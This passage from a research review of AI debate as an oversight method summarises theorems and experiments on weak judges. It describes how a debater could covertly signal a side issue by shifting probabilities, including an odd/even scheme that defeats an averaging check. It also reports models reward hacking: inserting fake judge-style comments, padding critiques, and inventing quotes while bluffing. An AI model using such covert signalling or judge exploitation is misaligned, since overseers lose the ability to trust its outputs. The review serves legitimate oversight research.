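This kind of signalling appears to be slow. For a plan with $K = 1$, $d$ is 150, so $\Delta$ must be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, and for the 6,000 judgements in the caffeine review, $\Delta^2 T$ is about 0.001. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out a constant. The theorem gives a minimum for what Alice reveals, and it assumes that the outcome of every step has a probability between 1% and 99%.

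Under their remedy, Bob can also claim that Alice's probabilities have been too high or too low on average over the last $W$ rounds. Holland and colleagues prove that Alice then wins at most one time in 150 if she shifts all her probabilities by at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$, and still wins at least three fifths of the time if she doesn't shift them and her answer is true. To catch a shift of 1/2,400, Bob needs a window of 256 rounds. Checking that window takes about 5.1 billion human answers if the judge estimates the human answer in each round as precisely as in the original protocol.

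Alice can also get around this check by raising her probabilities in odd rounds and lowering them in even rounds to signal one thing, and doing the reverse to signal the other. The shifts cancel out in the average but reveal just as much. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't keep the side issue secret. They also suggest limiting the length of debates, the precision of the probabilities, or access to the transcript, but they haven't analysed how these limits would affect the verdicts.

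The remedy doesn't apply directly to the bridge, because there Alice chooses between whole pieces of evidence and doesn't shift any probabilities. The measure also counts only what the debate truthfully reveals about the side issue, so it would miss how far Alice had persuaded the judge of something false, such as neglect when the real cause was bad weather. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative that compares the judge's final beliefs with the ones Alice wants to produce, but their theorems don't use it, and they didn't test any human judges.

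An opponent may not help either, since Bob wins by showing that the bridge is safe and has little reason to correct a false impression about who damaged it. A judge who intends to act on that impression should first have the debaters argue about who damaged the bridge as a separate question.

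## What experiments with less informed and weaker judges found

In the usual debate experiment, the judge has to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a science-fiction story, seeing only the debaters' arguments and quotes from the story. The stories come from QuALITY, a public collection of reading-comprehension questions. Researchers mostly use its hard questions, which most people got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and everyone got right with unlimited time.

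This setup models a judge who has too much to read well. The story stands in for the company's records, and general knowledge is little help because the events are fictional. But it is a poor model of a judge who can't understand the material, since anyone who can follow the debate could also read the story and answer the question. It also guarantees that one of the two answers is right and that a debater is arguing for it, a guarantee that a regulator doesn't have.

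### People as debaters

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people argue about QuALITY stories for one or two turns. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists these debates among the tests in which the judge could see the story. That access may have left the debaters with little to add.

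*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* hid the story and used more skilled debaters. Twelve of its 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. They took turns as debaters and judges, and GPT-4 replaced the debaters in some sessions. The comparison was consultancy, with a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly this often:

| | Human debaters or consultants | GPT-4 |
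|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

The ten-point gap for humans comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The two groups also weren't perfectly matched, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and only developed the consultancy version in June. Debates were shorter, though, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies.

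Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so consultancy with GPT-4 may look good mainly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judge. It was also a weak debater. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Judges gave probabilities as well as verdicts, and their score was the base-two logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they extended the session. They averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for length explains only part of the low consultancy score. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence scores about −0.83 before the penalty.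 The rest of the gap came from judges being very confident in some wrong answers.

The judges got only about 24 of the human debates wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. Better debaters would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. Some of the errors may not be real errors, because the debaters considered about one answer in ten arguable. The researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time.

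### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues got better results from model debaters a year later. Their strongest debater wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. In the final test, 21 people judged questions about 47 stories, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same questions:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
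| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With consultancy, human judges did about as well as those who had questioned GPT-4 in the earlier study, but with debate their accuracy was ten points higher than in that study. Much of this improvement probably came from the extensive work Khan and colleagues had put into selecting arguments and refining the debaters' instructions.

They also varied how persuasive the systems were, using several models and different numbers of drafts. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Persuasiveness seemed to help the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, as debate's supporters hope. This is some evidence for the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

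But part of the advantage may come from how companies train their models. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and reduced these concessions by choosing the most plausible wrong answers. A deceptive model wouldn't concede, so the experiment may overstate how easily honest debaters win.

Human judges were somewhat underconfident. Keeping only the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence leaves 65% of the questions and raises accuracy to 94%. A regulator could act on those verdicts and send the other questions to someone who reads the file. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was much less reliable. The model sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet was more than 98% confident both times.

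Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference for human judges and slightly hurt the model judges. Extra rounds didn't help the model judges either, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters had the same information. The questions in the last set were about images that the judge and debaters could all see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three older or smaller ones.

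When the article was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than with no help. But every judge was most accurate when it read the article itself. A weak judge should therefore read any file that is short enough for it to read and understand.

The results were much weaker for the five sets without a hidden article. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse, possibly because it couldn't follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was as strong as the debaters, so its result is little evidence about weak judges.

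The contrast suggests that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from finding evidence. When Bob quotes a sentence the judge couldn't have seen, the judge learns a new fact, which may settle the question without difficult reasoning. If the judge already has all the facts, Bob has to supply reasoning the judge can follow but wouldn't have thought of. Kenton and colleagues suspect that model judges were also at a disadvantage because their training had prepared them to answer questions, not to judge debates.

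Debate still beat consultancy on every type of question, but consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. If the consultant is assigned an answer at random, the judge learns nothing from which answer it defends. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 90% of the time but catches none of the consultant's errors.

To study this more realistic case, Kenton and colleagues looked only at consultancies in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges believed these consultants about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In the matching debates, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate, so someone who just wants an answer might prefer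 the consultant. For training, catching errors matters more, because a judge who rewards wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

### Which weak judges benefit from a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who has all the material but lacks the skill to assess it. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model acted as critic. The critic could agree with the solution, unlike the debaters in the story experiments, who had to take opposite sides. The weaker judge then said whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic.

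The score was *macro-F1*, which doesn't reward a judge for always giving the more common verdict. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong",

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge gave that verdict correctly, $FP$ the times it gave it incorrectly, and $FN$ the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 80% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only about 44%, because its $F_1$ for "wrong" is zero.

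Elasky and colleagues also reviewed how often the judge, when its verdict was correct, had worked through the solution itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, points | Judge checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
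| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, mostly because the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Debate did not help the other two judges.

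In all five pairs, including the two in which debate failed, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. So debate can fail even when checking is easier than producing. The critic also has to be better at checking than the judge would be alone, which was true only of the first three pairs, and the judge has to test what the critic says. The last two judges checked less for themselves once they had seen a criticism, and tended to treat it as testimony to summarise.

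In a forum post about the experiment, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case where the critic helped. The task was to build a tree of $n$ points so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number $s$. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. The smallest possible total comes from attaching every other point directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size $n$ and the other $n-1$ have size 1, which makes

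$$n + (n-1) = 2n - 1.$$

The proposer's program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples, made a table of checks and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case where the program fails. For three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program doesn't reject a total of 3. The judge worked through this case itself and changed its verdict. Checking this one small case was enough, so the judge didn't need to know how to solve the problem.

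In a case from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly and clearly described how the program failed when the input was 0, but the judge still got the verdict wrong. The judge made another table of checks, which included a special rule for 0 that the program did not have. Reading the code would have shown that there was no such rule.

Almost the entire benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairs where debate helped, a judge that saw only the solution and that message reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A regulator may therefore get most of the value from a single independent critique, at least for errors that one message can expose. This would not apply to a fault that takes forty steps to narrow down.

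With only five pairs, it is hard to tell which condition matters most, because both held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two. The judges in those three pairs were also the most capable. The result for Qwen3.5-35B also depended on its instructions. The original instructions encouraged scepticism, which made it reject many correct solutions in the consultancy version. With simpler instructions, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

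The method also needs a connection between a bad step and a wrong answer. In pilot debates about olympiad mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final number through nonsensical steps. A critic could expose one of these steps without showing that the answer was wrong.

### Debate as a training reward

All these experiments asked models to debate without training them to win. Training could change the outcome, because rewarding a model for convincing a judge gives it an incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it can raise a model's reward while its work gets worse.

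*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026, using RLAIF, a form of training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Alice, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems. In the baseline, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, Bob criticised the solution before the judge voted. Bob was the same model as Alice with different instructions, and training improved it in both roles. The judge stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

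In the baseline, Alice soon learned to cheat by adding comments to her solutions that were made to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these fake comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob present, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% in the baseline. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed

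$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The stability matters more than the two points. Someone who trains a model on questions without known answers can't see when its accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop the baseline.

In early debate trials, Bob also exploited the judge's preference for long texts. His critiques grew longer and longer, and he won nearly every debate. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words. They think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. But word limits also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

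The team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Bob began to bluff. He invented quotes from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and the judge often believed him. A program that checks quotes would have caught some of this. Letting Alice reply helped the judge, and Alice's accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but their judges were stronger and nobody had trained their critics to win.

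In another test, the researchers trained Bob with the correct answers. He became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong when that was his task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore know the right verdict and still struggle to get the judge to accept it. This may be partly because the judge rules only on the final answer. If Bob shows that a step is faulty, the judge may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong, and a weak judge can't do that.

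Two other experiments from 2026 are less encouraging, according to the Google DeepMind team. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several drafts as a substitute for training. They found that rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

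### Images, and a judge who learns

A 2026 forum post reported a version of the 2018 digit experiment that added the missing comparison with consultancy. The judge was a small image classifier that saw four of the 36 squares in a picture of a digit, an item of clothing or an everyday object. Either a consultant chose all four squares, or two debaters chose two each. In both cases, the system had to say what the picture showed, and it tried to pick the answer it could best convince the judge of.

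When the judge had learned only from random squares, a consultant's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of pictures, as it searched harder for convincing squares, while accuracy in debate stayed almost level. This resembles what happened to Alice with and without Bob. But debate was at most about three points better than averaging the judge's opinion over random squares, which needs no debaters. Debate helped mainly because each debater's opponent stopped it from exploiting rare combinations of squares that confuse the judge.

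The advantage disappeared when the judge could learn from the evidence that consultants or debaters showed it. When the judge could see the system's claim, consultancy reached 94.4% on digits and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. The judge mostly learned to believe the claim while punishing lies it could detect. If this also holds for language models, some of debate's measured advantage comes from judges who don't know how the other side chose its evidence. It may not hold, because these debaters couldn't make arguments, and four squares leave little room for reasoning. A human judge can also learn only a limited amount about how a system selects evidence.

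### Wider gaps, longer sources and human judges

Supervision probably gets harder as the gap in skill between judge and debater grows. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this in four games, including debate, the party game Mafia and a search for hidden backdoors in code. They expressed the gap in points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, but success fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

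Engels and colleagues also considered chains of supervision, in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. Smaller gaps between systems make each link more reliable but require more links. If each link works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five works about 59% of the time.

The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater can't fully explain how much the judge gains from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the puzzles and its debater solved 63%, yet it gained as much as a judge that was nearly as good as its debater. The gain may depend on how well the judge can check the critic's objections. A judge who can't solve a puzzle may still be able to see that one square has the wrong colour.

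Researchers can only test the debaters available today, so they have to extrapolate to stronger ones. Khan and colleagues found that judges did better as debaters became more persuasive, but Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect on other questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns that its human debaters may have missed a dishonest strategy. Training is a harsher test. During training in the Google DeepMind experiment, Bob quickly learned that the judge preferred long critiques.

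The stories are also far shorter than a company's records. In the human debates, debaters revealed an average of about 970 characters of a story, less than 0.1% of a 400-page file with 3,000 characters per page. Even skilled debaters overlooked important evidence in stories that one person can read in an hour, and they would presumably overlook more in a large archive. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their results carry over to debates that need far more evidence, such as those about the scientific literature. They also note that a strong model may know things from its training that it can't quote.

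These experiments all need an answer key to measure how often the judge is right. This favours mathematics, code and reading comprehension over questions such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a director should have known about the shipments. A critic might still find a hidden assumption in the plan or a contradiction in the director's account, but without an objective answer to check against, the judge may find it harder to tell a good objection from a merely persuasive one.

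Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and the Google DeepMind team used only models as judges. People judged the story debates better than GPT-4-Turbo did in 2024, but today's models are much stronger. Models may also fail in different ways from people. Models that judge each other often have similar training, so they may share blind spots that a lawyer wouldn't have. A lawyer might ignore Bob's capital letters but stop checking his claims carefully after the fiftieth critique of the day.
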